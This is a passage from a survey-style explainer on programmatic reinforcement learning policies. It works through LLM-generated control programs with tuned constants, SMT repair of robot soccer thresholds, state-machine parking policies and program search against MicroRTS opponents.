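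Moraes and Lelis also played their programs against the winners of the last three MicroRTS competitions, and won 73 percent of the time on average, counting a draw as half a win. Those opponents had been built for only two of the six maps, and on these two the programs won 51 and 86 percent of the time. Their weakest result on those two maps was 41 percent, against a neural agent on the smaller one, where detailed control of individual units matters and the programs' language doesn't provide it.

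### Tuning the numbers separately

A search that changes a program's structure and numbers together may also discard a good structure that scores badly because its numbers are wrong. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) tune the numbers separately. A language model with seven billion parameters writes control programs in Python, using two earlier programs in its prompt. The system replaces every number in a new program with a placeholder, then tunes the placeholder values through 100 rounds of trial and error in the simulator. It stores programs by their structure, so two that differ only in their numbers count as one.

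For the task of swinging up a pendulum, it found a program equivalent to this:

```
if abs(angle) > pi / 6.512:
    push in the direction of the swing
else:
    push 9.437 * sin(angle) - 2.746 * velocity
```

The angle is zero when the pendulum is upright. The program pumps energy into the swing when the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, and balances the pendulum when it is closer. The language model supplied this two-part plan, and the tuner set the numbers in it.

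Bosio and colleagues gave the search the same amount of time with and without tuning. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 159.1 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1 robot, walking backwards | 33.8 | 152.5 |

Tuning helped most on the four-legged robots, which have the most joints to coordinate. The paper also reports that with tuning, the search needed less than a tenth as many iterations to reach a given score. But each iteration requires far more simulation. On the walking and running tasks, a score is an average over ten episodes of 1,000 steps, so if each tuning round does the same, one program takes a million steps instead of 10,000. A tenth as many iterations could still mean ten times as many simulator steps. The extra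 simulation adds little time here, because it runs on ordinary processors while the language model is running on graphics cards.

Bosio and colleagues give no results for a neural policy. *EliteTable* (2026), which edits constants and structure together, does not compare its efficiency with that of neural training under matched conditions. It is therefore unclear whether either approach learns from less data than a neural network does.

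### Repairing a program with human knowledge

When a program is nearly right, a person who can see the fault may save the search many rollouts by fixing it. Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, proposed using such repairs to train neural networks. Their method turns a network into a program, which a person or an automatic tool then repairs. It trains a network to imitate the repaired program and improves that network by policy gradient. These steps can be repeated until the policy is good enough.

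They tested parts of this on CartPole, capped at 200 steps. They trained a deliberately poor network, extracted a decision tree from it with VIPER, and edited the tree by hand. One edit made the cart move in the direction the pole was leaning.

| Version of the tree | Tree's reward | Network after imitation | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 9.28 | 10.64 | 38.65 |
| Partly repaired | 104.0 | 66 | 79.03 |
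| Fully repaired | 200.0 | 185 | 176.8 |

Further training, with 25 rounds of ten runs or at most 50,000 environment steps, raised the unrepaired network's reward by 28 points. The edits raised the tree's reward by 191 points without using the environment, apart from any runs needed to check them. However, the people who made the edits already knew how to balance a pole. Some of the benefit was also lost when a network imitated the repaired tree, and further training made the best network slightly worse. The repaired tree was the best policy on this task, so the experiment gives little reason to turn it back into a network.

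### Letting a solver choose the new numbers

A person can often see what a robot should have done without knowing which number to change. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) uses only such corrections to adjust hand-written state machines, which switch a robot between behaviours such as going to a ball and kicking it. After a run, a roboticist marks a few moments in the log when the robot was in the wrong state and gives the right one. An SMT solver, the kind of logic tool that Verma and colleagues also used to fit programs, then finds new thresholds for switching between states.

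In their example, a soccer robot goes to the ball until all of these conditions hold, and then kicks:

```
aim_error < aimMargin
distance  < maxDist
sideways  < maxDist * sin(viewAngle)
time      > lastKick + kickTimeout
```

`maxDist` is 80 and the view angle is 30 degrees, so the sideways limit is 40. In the log, the ball is 30 units ahead and 40 to the side, at a distance of 50. The roboticist says the robot should have kicked. The other three conditions held, but the robot didn't kick because the ball's sideways distance of 40 was not less than the limit.

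The solver inserts the logged readings into the conditions and leaves the thresholds unknown. It then minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i + \sum_j |\delta_j|,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change to threshold $j$, and $w_i$ is zero if the new thresholds satisfy correction $i$ and a fixed penalty $H$ if they don't. Any `maxDist` above 80 would satisfy this correction. The published answer is 80.5, which moves the sideways limit to 40.25.

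We can check what else changes, assuming the aim and timing conditions hold:

| Ball ahead | Ball to the side | Distance | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 50 | Go to ball | Kick |
| 60 | 40.1 | 72.2 | Go to ball | Kick |
| 80.2 | 0 | 80.2 | Go to ball | Kick |
| 30 | 41 | 50.8 | Go to ball | Go to ball |
| 30 | 20 | 36.1 | Kick | Kick |

After the repair, the robot still kicks everywhere it did before, and the area from which it kicks grows by only about 1.3 percent. But `maxDist` appears in two conditions, so a correction meant for a ball to the side also lets the robot kick at balls farther ahead. Widening the view angle would have avoided this, but the solver can't change the angle because it is inside a sine function, which such solvers don't handle.

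Correcting the state in the fourth row as well would require a `maxDist` above 82, a change of more than 2. With $H = 1$, leaving this correction unsatisfied incurs a smaller penalty.

On the full soccer attacker, the solver took 10 milliseconds to raise the success rate in simulation from 44 to 89 percent. An exhaustive search over six thresholds took 1,300 hours of processor time to reach the same rate. In a separate test, an expert given 30 minutes to adjust the thresholds by hand raised the rate only from 42 to 44 percent, while two corrections raised it to 89 percent. On a real robot, five corrections in two rounds raised the rate from about 25 to about 85 percent.

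The 10 milliseconds do not include the time needed to run the robot and study the log. The results also depend heavily on which corrections are chosen. When Holtz and colleagues drew corrections at random from a set of 40, the average success rate peaked at 87 percent, after 23 corrections. A follow-up, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020), extends the tests to autonomous driving. Neither paper repairs programs found by a search, though many of those also depend on explicit thresholds.

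### What local edits cannot mend

Adjusting thresholds can't fix a program that receives the same readings in two situations that require different actions. Holtz and colleagues note that the right moment to kick depends on the friction between ball and carpet, but the conditions above don't include friction. If the robot should kick on one carpet but not on another at the same readings, any threshold setting will be wrong on one of them. The robot then needs a new sensor reading or separate thresholds for each carpet.

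Other faults are in the program's structure. The solver can't add a state or a transition, so it can't help a robot that lacks the behaviour it needs. One of the LEAPS programs that Trivedi and colleagues gave to non-experts was supposed to put a marker in each of four corners, but it scored 0.25. It consisted of one step forward, more than twenty right turns and one `putMarker`, with no loop and no numbers to adjust. One person fixed it by adding a loop that runs four times, each time walking along a wall, putting down a marker and turning. People raised the average score to 0.75 with three edits and to 0.92 with five.

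A search that can change a program's structure may still get stuck at a local optimum, where no single edit raises the return. Suppose an improvement needs two edits that don't help separately, and each appears in one neighbour in 250. If they occur independently, one neighbour in 62,500 contains both, so a step that tries 250 neighbours has a 0.4 percent chance of finding the pair. In DoorKey, many searches stop at a return of 0.5 for this kind of reason.

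A different starting program can get past this obstacle. Liu and colleagues started their search from programs written by GPT-4. Their return on DoorKey also began at about 0.5, but their search converged in about half the budget that the other methods had used while still stuck. They attribute this to the starting programs, which already had one part for the marker and another for the goal. Two programs with the same return can therefore differ greatly in how likely repair is to improve them, and a search guided only by return can't distinguish them.

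## How can a program handle tasks longer than those it was trained on?

A policy can handle every situation in training and still fail on a new task because the task takes longer. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car leaving a parking space between two other cars. Going forward, back and forward again is enough in a wide space, but in a narrow one each movement covers less ground, so the car has to go back and forth more often. A policy that learned the fixed sequence fails there, but one that learned to repeat the cycle until there is room to leave can succeed. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalization, meaning success on tasks that need more repetitions of a behaviour than training did.

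Repetition usually requires memory. Halfway between the two parked cars, the sensor readings can be much the same whether the car is driving forward or reversing, so a policy that sees only those readings can't tell which movement to continue. In a Karel program, the current position in the code serves as memory, and some of the loops LEAPS found kept working on much larger grids. Parking needs so little memory that, as *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* points out, even a decision tree could encode the cycle if its inputs included the last action.

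### State machine policies

A state machine policy consists of a few modes. Each mode has an action rule, which turns the current observation into an action, and conditions for switching to other modes. The policy stays in one mode until a condition holds, so the current mode is its memory. *Discovering Temporal Structure (2025)*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, traces the idea of building policies from state machines to 1997 work on hierarchies of partially specified machines. In that work people designed the structure by hand, whereas Inala and colleagues learn it.

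This is the policy they learned for parking. Positive steering is to the left, $x$ is the car's sideways position (which falls as the car moves left into the lane), and $\theta$ is its heading in radians.

| Mode | Speed | Steering | When to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | To mode 2 if the gap ahead is at most 0.31; to mode 3 if $x \le -1.13$ |
| 2. Backward and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | To mode 1 if the gap behind is at most 0.33 |
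| 3. Forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | Stop if $\theta \le 1.58$ |

A heading of 1.58 is almost exactly 90 degrees, which means the car is parallel to the lane.

The next table shows one episode, in which the car starts with 1 metre free at each end. The distances are invented and ignore how turning the car changes the gaps.

| Leg | Mode | Gap ahead afterwards | Gap behind afterwards | What ends the leg |
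|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.69 | Car ahead is close |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | Car behind is close |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.69 | Car ahead is close |
| 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | Car behind is close |
| 5 | 1 | clear | clear | $x$ reaches −1.13 |
| 6 | 3 | clear | clear | $\theta$ falls to 1.58 |

Driving forward with the wheels turned left swings the nose left, and so does reversing with the wheels turned right. By leg 5 the car points far enough left to pass the car ahead.

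With 2 metres free in total, a full leg between the two cars covers 2 − 0.31 − 0.33 = 1.36 metres. With only 1 metre free, it covers 0.36 metres, so the car needs nearly four times as many legs to drive the same distance. The same policy handles both cases because it doesn't fix the number of legs.

The thresholds still limit how small a space the policy can handle. If the free space is 0.64 metres or less, a car in the middle of it meets both switching conditions at once, and the policy flips between modes 1 and 2 without moving the car. Inala and colleagues show that a person can edit such a policy by hand. In one edit, they lowered both thresholds to 0.1. By the same arithmetic, this lowers the limit to 0.2 metres and lengthens a leg in the narrower space from 0.36 to 0.8 metres. However, the car then comes much closer to its neighbours.

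### A teacher that adapts to its student

Learning this policy means choosing modes, conditions and numbers together. Inala and colleagues tried to optimize them all directly, using a continuous encoding of the discrete choices. The results were poor even in training because the search kept getting stuck in local optima. Their own method, adaptive teaching, uses a teacher to solve individual cases and a student to turn those solutions into one state machine.

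1. For each of several starting positions, the teacher computes a loop-free plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions with a duration for each.
2. The student groups the segments of all the plans into modes.
3. It fits an action rule to the segments in each mode.
4. It searches for conditions that would switch modes at the times when the segments end.
5. The teacher computes new plans, now favouring ones that the student's machine would be likely to produce, and the process repeats.

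The teacher's problem is much easier than the student's. A plan is just a list of actions and durations, with no conditions. The teacher can adjust these by gradient methods because it has a model of how the car moves, and it can solve each starting position separately. However, a plan for one parking space is useless in another.

For a starting position $x_0$ and the current state machine $\pi$, the teacher looks for the plan $\tau$ that maximizes

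$$\lambda R(\tau) + \log p(\tau\mid\pi, x_0).$$

$R$ is the reward, which is zero for a plan that reaches the goal safely and negative otherwise. The second term measures how closely the plan matches the student, since $p$ is the probability that the student's machine would produce this plan. The student then maximizes the sum of $\log p(\tau_k\mid\pi, x_k)$ over all the plans.

The closeness term is necessary because many plans solve the same case. The teacher might find a plan that starts by reversing for one gap, and a plan that starts forward with much sharper steering for a slightly different gap. Both plans could earn the full reward, but no small state machine reproduces both. PROPEL addresses a similar problem by training its network as a small correction to the current program.

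In all the experiments $\lambda$ is 100, so reward weighs heavily in a plan's score. Suppose plan A has reward 0 and log-probability −40, plan B has reward 0 and log-probability −5, and plan C has reward −0.5 and log-probability −1. Their scores are −40, −5 and −51. The teacher picks B because it succeeds and is easier for the student to imitate than A. C comes last even though it is closest to the student.

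In one of the paper's illustrations, the teacher's first-round plans for two starting positions both earned the maximum reward of 0, but the student scored −0.30 and −0.36. The teacher's plans could not score any higher in the second round, yet the student improved to −0.15 and −0.04, probably because the new plans were easier to imitate.

### Grouping the segments

The student has to work from whole plans because the mode is hidden. A recorded action shows that the car drove forward to the left, but not which mode of the machine being learned should produce that action. With four possible modes, there are $4^{100}$ ways to assign modes to the segments in ten plans of ten segments each, which is too many to list.

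Inala and colleagues use expectation maximization, a standard method for fitting a model with hidden labels. It alternates between estimating the probability that each segment belongs to each mode and refitting the modes with those probabilities as weights. For example, suppose one segment has a steering value of 0.30 and belongs to mode 1 with probability 1, while another has a value of 0.40 and belongs to it with probability 0.65. The new steering value for mode 1 is the weighted average, (0.30 + 0.65 × 0.40)/1.65, or about 0.34.

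A good switching condition becomes true when a segment ends and not before. If the forward segments end with gaps ahead of 0.29 and 0.33, a condition such as "gap ahead at most 0.31" fits them well. The student tries different sensors and thresholds, starting with a single comparison and adding more one at a time. This greedy search avoids trying every combination, but it can miss a condition whose parts help only when combined.

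### Results on the control tasks

Inala and colleagues trained each method five times, kept the policy that did best in training, and tested it on conditions outside the training range. They trained the neural policies with PPO, using 10 million steps of experience.

| Task | Training | Test | State machine on test | PPO on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Cars 12–13.5 m apart | 11–12 m | All runs succeed | Poor |
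| Quadcopter, visible obstacles | 40 m course | 80 m | Some late collisions | Poor |
| Quadcopter, hidden obstacles | 60 m course | 120 m | Some late collisions | Poor, as in training |
| CartPole | 5 s, pole length 0.5 | 300 s, pole length 1.0 | All runs succeed | Poor |
| Pendulum | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | All runs succeed | Succeeds, but slower |
| Swimmer | Segment length 1 | 0.75 | All runs succeed | Succeeds, but slower |
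| Acrobot | Masses 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–2 | Succeeds | Succeeds, but slower |
| MountainCar | Power 0.0005–0.0015 | 0.0003–0.0005 | Succeeds | Succeeds, and faster |

The neural policies worked when only the mass, power or size of the system changed. They failed when the course or the run became longer, or the parking space tighter, and these changes test repetition most directly. A recurrent network, which has its own memory, did even worse and often failed in training, so memory alone was not enough, at least with this training method.

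Another experiment suggests that poor generalization is only part of the network's difficulty with parking. Inala and colleagues gradually widened the training range to include the narrow spaces used in the test. The network's test performance rose at first, then fell because the network was also getting worse at the training task. In some settings, a state machine trained only on wider spaces did better than a network trained on the full range.

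The comparison gives the state machines an advantage, because their teacher uses a model of the environment and PPO does not. Inala and colleagues reply that PPO already achieves almost perfect training scores on most tasks, and that a model could be learned from data. Keeping the best of five runs also hides how often the method fails. In the 2025 rerun in *Common Benchmarks*, the method was much less reliable on parking.

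The eight machines each have two to four modes. Inala and colleagues say that the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, so learning the right one could take an exponential amount of data. Their method suits tasks that repeat one simple behaviour.

### Whole programs as modes

In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), Lin, Lee and colleagues tried to combine this kind of repetition with more complex behaviours. Each mode of the policy is a complete Karel program, and a neural network decides which program runs next. A later version, *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (2024), calls these programs "programmatic options". In reinforcement learning, an option is a behaviour that controls the agent for several steps and then hands control back.

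The method takes its programs from a latent space like that of LEAPS. The programs must be effective, meaning that each earns some reward. They must also be diverse, because copies of the best program would add nothing, and compatible, because a program that earns a high reward on its own may leave the robot somewhere the others can't continue from.

To find the next program for the set, the search gives each candidate vector $z$ the score

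$$G(z) = \sigma(-c)\cdot\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D} R_i.$$

The second factor tests compatibility. The method builds $D$ random sequences from the candidate and the programs already chosen, runs each from start to finish, and averages their rewards $R_i$. The first factor encourages diversity. It uses the sigmoid $\sigma$ and $c$, the highest cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and the vectors already chosen. An exact repeat has $c = 1$ and a factor of 0.27, while a vector at right angles to the others has $c = 0$ and a factor of 0.5. The repeat therefore scores higher only if its average reward is nearly twice as large. The first factor compares vectors, which only roughly indicates whether the programs behave differently.

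The search runs ten attempts for each program and keeps the best result, until it has three or five programs. Reinforcement learning then trains a network to switch between them. The network receives the whole grid and the identity of the last program, and outputs a probability for each possible next program and for stopping. HPRL also uses a network to choose programs in sequence, but that network must output a new latent vector each time. Choosing from a short fixed list is easier and makes it natural to reuse the same program many times.

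### Karel tasks with thousands of actions

Lin and colleagues designed five tasks that take more than 3,000 actions, compared with at most 500 for the earlier Karel tasks. In Inf-Harvester the robot has to collect nearly 400 markers, because new ones keep appearing. In Up-N-Down it climbs and descends a staircase and loses reward for leaving the stairs. In Farmer it has to both place and collect markers. In Inf-DoorKey it moves through four rooms, where some doors open when it picks up a marker and others when it puts one down. In Seesaw it has to walk a long way between markers.

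The table gives mean returns over five seeds. In "Single actions", the same kind of switching network chooses between actions such as `move` instead of programs.

| Method | Seesaw | Up-N-Down | Farmer | Inf-DoorKey | Inf-Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| HPRL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Hill climbing on programs | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
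| PPO network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Single actions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Programs, random switching | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Programs chosen without diversity | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Programs chosen without compatibility | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Full method | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The full method clearly does best on four tasks. Its switching network takes the whole grid as input, while a Karel program has only five perceptions, so the comparison with LEAPS and hill climbing is uneven. But the PPO network and the single-action version also take the whole grid as input and do much worse on those four tasks, so the programs must contribute to the full method's lead as well. On Inf-Harvester, where one sweeping behaviour is enough, hill climbing finds a single program that does better than the full method.

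The method scored 1.00 on DoorKey, one of the ten shorter Karel tasks, where local search often gets stuck after the first stage. Lin and colleagues say it outperforms LEAPS and HPRL on eight of the ten, but by their own figures it ties with HPRL on six, beats it on three and loses to it on OneStroke.

A test of inductive generalization used versions of Farmer and Inf-Harvester up to 16 times longer than those in training, without further training. The longest run took 48,000 steps. The method lost a smaller percentage of its performance than LEAPS and HPRL did. On Farmer this is weak evidence, because the other two started with scores of 0.03 or less and had little performance to lose. The length of the runs is more informative, since it shows that the network can keep reusing its programs far beyond the training horizon.

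### What can a reader learn from the programs?

A person can read and change the condition for every switch in the parking policy, but in the Karel version only the modes are readable. Lin and colleagues list the programs their agent chose in one run of Inf-DoorKey: 5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, 4 and 5. Programs 1 and 5 can pick up markers, programs 3, 4 and 5 can put them down, and program 2 moves between rooms. A reader can follow what happened, but can't tell from the programs why number 4 ran twice in a row or what would run next in a different maze.

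This is a serious gap because the agent's performance depends heavily on the switching. With random switching, the same programs scored between 0.01 and 0.15. A reader can still draw some conclusions about the whole agent from the programs. For example, if none of them contains `putMarker`, the agent can never put down a marker, whatever the network chooses. But the order of events, and whether the agent finishes the task, depend on the network.

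Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the network is hard to interpret and use an existing technique to extract a state machine from it, which shows which program follows which. To predict the next switch, a reader also has to know what in the grid triggers it. The parking policy contains explicit conditions for switching, such as "gap ahead at most 0.31", but a network that takes the whole grid as input has no such conditions to extract.

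### Options inside a single program

Another approach builds the policy from options and leaves the network out of the finished policy. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) gives a large language model a description of the task and the grammar, and asks it to write programs. These rarely solve the task, but their parts may be useful, so the system extracts every fragment that corresponds to a nonterminal. From "if markersPresent then pickMarker, move" it would get the whole statement, the sequence `pickMarker; move`, and each of the two actions. It discards the bare condition, which can't produce an action.

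The system then drops fragments that behave the same as others, much as Moraes and Lelis did for their library. Hill climbing builds the final policy by repeatedly mutating a program. Each mutation replaces part of the current program with one of these options 60 percent of the time and with random code otherwise. The random code keeps every program in the language reachable. Moraes and colleagues say the search can benefit from thousands of options, while earlier methods could use up to hundreds.

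The result is an ordinary program whose loops and conditions determine when each option runs. A reader can inspect both the options and the rules for switching between them, though a program assembled from many fragments may still be long. The method is mainly meant to find good policies with fewer rollouts, rather than to extend them to longer tasks. On MicroRTS and the stricter version of Karel, it learned from fewer samples than versions that had no options or had to learn them from experience. MicroRTS also has an opponent, so the search solves a new reinforcement learning problem in every round of self-play.

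## How are programs found for strategy games against an opponent?

In a two-player game, a program's return also depends on the opponent. A program that wins every match against one opponent may lose every match against another. So the search has to choose opponents to train against as well as programs to try.

### A small strategy game and its language

Most of this research uses MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues (2018), in *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition*, explain that it lets researchers study the basic problems of such games without the engineering that a commercial game like StarCraft requires. Workers harvest resources and construct buildings. A base trains more workers, and a barracks trains Light, Heavy and Ranged fighters, the last of which attack from a distance. The maps used in this research range from 8×8 to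 64×64 cells. Each player has 100 milliseconds to choose actions for all its units at once. Ten units with five options each would have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible combinations of actions.

The scripting language avoids this by working with high-level commands such as "harvest" and "attack the closest enemy". The following program, slightly rewritten, comes from Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*:

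```
for each unit u:
    if u is not a worker:
        u.moveToUnit(Ally, LessHealthy)
        u.train(Ranged)
for each unit u:
    u.attackIfInRange()
    u.build(Barracks)
for each unit u:
    u.harvest(4)
    u.attack(LessHealthy)
```

The program runs from the top at every decision, and a unit keeps the first action it receives, so earlier lines have priority. Ranged units gather around their most damaged ally. A unit that has already reached its ally presumably has no move to make, so later lines can give it an action. Ranged units also shoot at enemies within range or, if there are none, go after enemies close to destruction. Four workers harvest. The program builds only one barracks, because training Ranged units then uses up all the resources. On a 24×24 map, the program won every match against COAC, a hand-written script that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition.

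### Why the latest opponent is not enough

The goal is a program whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

$$\max_{\sigma\in D}\;\min_{\sigma'\in D}\; U(\sigma,\sigma').$$

Here $D$ is the set of programs in the language, and $U$ is 1 if $\sigma$ beats $\sigma'$, 0 if they draw and −1 if $\sigma$ loses. Nobody can test a program against every other program in the language, so researchers use self-play. In each round, they fix one or more opponents and search for a best response, the program that does best against them. With the opponents fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and hill climbing with mutations of the syntax tree can tackle it. They then add the new program to the possible opponents for later rounds.

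The simplest version, iterated best response, trains each new program only against the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a search that starts with Rock finds Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again, so it makes no overall progress even though each program beats the one before it.

Suppose the language also contains a program, Counter, that checks what the opponent is doing and picks the right reply. The MicroRTS language has conditions for this, such as whether the opponent has a given number of Ranged units. The table shows each program's average score against different sets of opponents.

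| Opponents | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock and Paper | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, Paper and Scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Against Rock alone, Paper scores as well as Counter, and a random search will probably find Paper first because it is simpler. The same happens in each later round, so iterated best response can keep cycling through the three simple programs. If the search keeps Rock as an opponent after finding Paper, Counter already scores higher than every other program.

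Without Counter, no single program wins the game. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which a method that returns one deterministic program can't do. Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem in *Choosing Well Your Opponents* by assuming that one program in the language dominates the others, and they return the last program found.

### Which old opponents to keep

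Fictitious play tests each candidate against every earlier program, with equal weight on each. Old opponents therefore still count, but the number of matches per candidate keeps rising. With 50 opponents and a match from each of two starting positions, each candidate plays 100 matches, compared with two under iterated best response.

Double oracle is more selective. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response, not a neural network to imitate. Double oracle records the results between all the programs found so far, computes the equilibrium of the small game in which each player chooses one of them, and keeps only the opponents that the equilibrium uses. Moraes and colleagues show that this can discard too much, using a game called Poachers and Rangers, in which poachers attack some gates of a park and win if any of those gates is undefended. Suppose the known defences cover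 gate 2, gates 1, 2 and 4, and gates 1, 2 and 3. An attack on gates 1, 2 and 5 beats all of them, so the equilibrium uses only that attack. The next defence then does not need to cover gate 3, even though an earlier attack targeted it.

Their own method, Local Learner (2L), uses the candidates that the search has already tried. Most of these failed, but they show which opponents are still useful. In this example, the search for a new defence has tried four candidates, and the table marks which attacks beat them.

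| Candidate defence | Attack on 1 | Attack on 1, 2, 3 | Attack on 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | – | Wins | Wins |
| Gate 2 | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| Gates 1, 2, 3 | – | – | Wins |
| Gates 1, 2, 5 | – | Wins | – |

2L looks for the smallest set of attacks that beats all four candidates. Finding this set is computationally hard in general, so 2L repeatedly picks the attack that beats the most candidates not yet beaten. It might start with the attack on gates 1, 2 and 3, which beats three candidates, and then add the attack on gates 1, 2 and 5, which beats the fourth. The attack on gate 1 beats no other candidates, so 2L drops it. The next defence must cover gates 1, 2, 3 and 5.

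If the search had never tried the last candidate in the table, 2L would have kept only the attack on gates 1, 2 and 5, and made the same mistake as double oracle. To guard against this, 2L tests each new program against every program found so far. If a discarded program beats the new one, 2L brings it back and repeats the search. In the worst case a round could need as many searches as there are old programs, but Moraes and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the check made 2L more efficient overall.

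2L, fictitious play, iterated best response and double oracle were compared on two toy games and on MicroRTS. In Poachers and Rangers, where old opponents matter, 2L protected more gates with far fewer matches than any other method. Fictitious play came second and iterated best response last. In Climbing Monkeys, the monkey that climbs higher wins, so only the latest opponent matters. 2L did as well as iterated best response and double oracle, while fictitious play played unnecessary matches against opponents that every new program could already beat. On MicroRTS, over 40 runs per map, 2L was never worse than the other methods and often much better.

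### Guiding a search among losing programs

Choosing good opponents doesn't help much if every candidate loses to them. When Medeiros and colleagues search for a program that beats COAC, each candidate plays two matches, one from each starting position, and its score is the fraction it wins. Nearly every program scores zero at first, and one that builds a barracks but still loses scores no higher than one that does nothing.

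One remedy is to shrink the language. A count from the grammar that Medeiros and colleagues print gives 999 different commands once the types, directions and numbers are filled in. Nearly half of them, such as commands to build a worker or train a barracks, can never do anything. *Programmatic Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Mariño, Moraes and colleagues, 2021) automatically simplifies an earlier version of the language before searching it with self-play. According to Medeiros and colleagues, the method removes the instructions that aren't needed to imitate a given player. This makes the search smaller, but it could also remove an instruction that a stronger program would need, because the given player never used it.

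Mariño and colleagues also asked four professional programmers to write scripts for the game. The synthesized programs were competitive with the programmers' scripts and could beat methods that plan by searching through possible moves.

### What a weak player can contribute

Medeiros and colleagues find a starting point for the search by imitating a player. They record a few of the player's matches and look for a program that behaves like the player. Whenever the imitation improves, they also test the program against the real opponent. The search for a winning program then starts from the one that does best against that opponent. They call this program a sketch, although the later search can change any part of it.

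Their search method is simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end. It accepts a neighbour $p'$ of the current program $p$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\,\beta(\Psi(p')-\Psi(p))/T}\right),$$

where $\Psi$ is the score, $\beta$ is 200, and the temperature $T$ falls from 100 towards 1. A program that wins one match fewer out of two has a 37 percent chance of acceptance at a temperature of 100, and almost none at 10.

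One measure of imitation compares individual actions. The other compares outcomes, which in MicroRTS are how many units of each type the player trained and how many resources it collected. If the recorded player trained $n'$ units of a type and the program trained $n$, the similarity is $1 - |n-n'|/\max(n,n')$, so counts of 4 and 10 Ranged units give a similarity of 0.4. The final score averages these similarities.

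Comparing outcomes worked much better than comparing actions, because some of the most important actions are rare. A player may order a barracks only once in a game, so a program that never builds one can still match nearly all of the player's actions. But that program can't train any Ranged units, and comparing outcomes penalizes it for that.

One of the players imitated in MicroRTS was A3N, which plans by tree search and never beat COAC on any of the four maps. But programs that started from sketches of A3N reached win rates close to 100 percent against COAC when the search compared outcomes. Without a sketch, the search never beat COAC on the two larger maps. A3N already harvests, builds and trains units, and a search that starts from a random program has to discover all of that before it can win a match.

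The clearest test used Can't Stop, a dice game in which players advance markers and decide after each roll whether to stop and keep their progress or roll again and risk losing it. Medeiros and colleagues recorded three matches by each of three players. The table gives win rates against a strong hand-designed strategy, averaged over 30 runs.

| Player imitated | Imitation alone | Imitating outcomes, then searching for wins | Imitating actions, then searching for wins |
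|---|---|---|---|
| Human who won all three matches | 21% | 56% | 49% |
| The hand-designed strategy itself | 37% | 54% | 52% |
| Random player | 24% | 52% | 51% |

The random player wins only 2.8 percent of its matches, but the programs that started from it ended up slightly ahead of the strategy they were trained to beat. A random player stops about half the time, so some of its progress becomes permanent. To reproduce that result, a program must add up how far its markers have come and stop when the total is large enough, as a good player must. The search for wins can then change the formula. In one plotted run, similarity to the random player fell during this stage while the win rate rose.

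However, every Can't Stop search by Medeiros and colleagues filled two gaps in an outline they had written by hand. The outline already contained the threshold for stopping and a rule to stop whenever that would win the game. This probably explains why programs that only imitated the random player won far more often than that player did.

Neurally directed program search needs a neural oracle that performs well and can be queried about new situations. A recorded player in a strategy game doesn't have to play well or be available for queries, because it mainly influences where the search starts. It also matters less if the programming language can't express everything the player does. For example, the MicroRTS language can't express A3N's control of individual units, but it can express a program that trains a similar army.

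### Learning what to aim for

A recorded player isn't always available, and even when one is, it may have built the wrong army. *Show Me the Way!* (Aleixo and Lelis, 2023) replaces the recorded player with a target that the system learns. Its method, bilevel search, looks for a program and a set of target features at the same time. The features count the Worker, Light, Heavy and Ranged units trained, the bases and barracks built, and the resources collected.

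1. Choose a target, favouring feature values that have led to wins.
2. Start from the stored program whose own features come closest to it.
3. Run simulated annealing to find a program that beats the opponent. If two programs do equally well, prefer the one closer to the target.
4. Store the programs tried, and use their results to update the estimates of which features lead to wins.

Suppose the target is 8 Workers, 1 barracks and 6 Ranged units. One program trains 4 Workers and does nothing else, while another trains 4 Workers and builds a barracks. Both lose, but the same similarity formula gives the first program 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 and the second 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5. The search therefore moves to the second, which needs one more command to train Ranged units.

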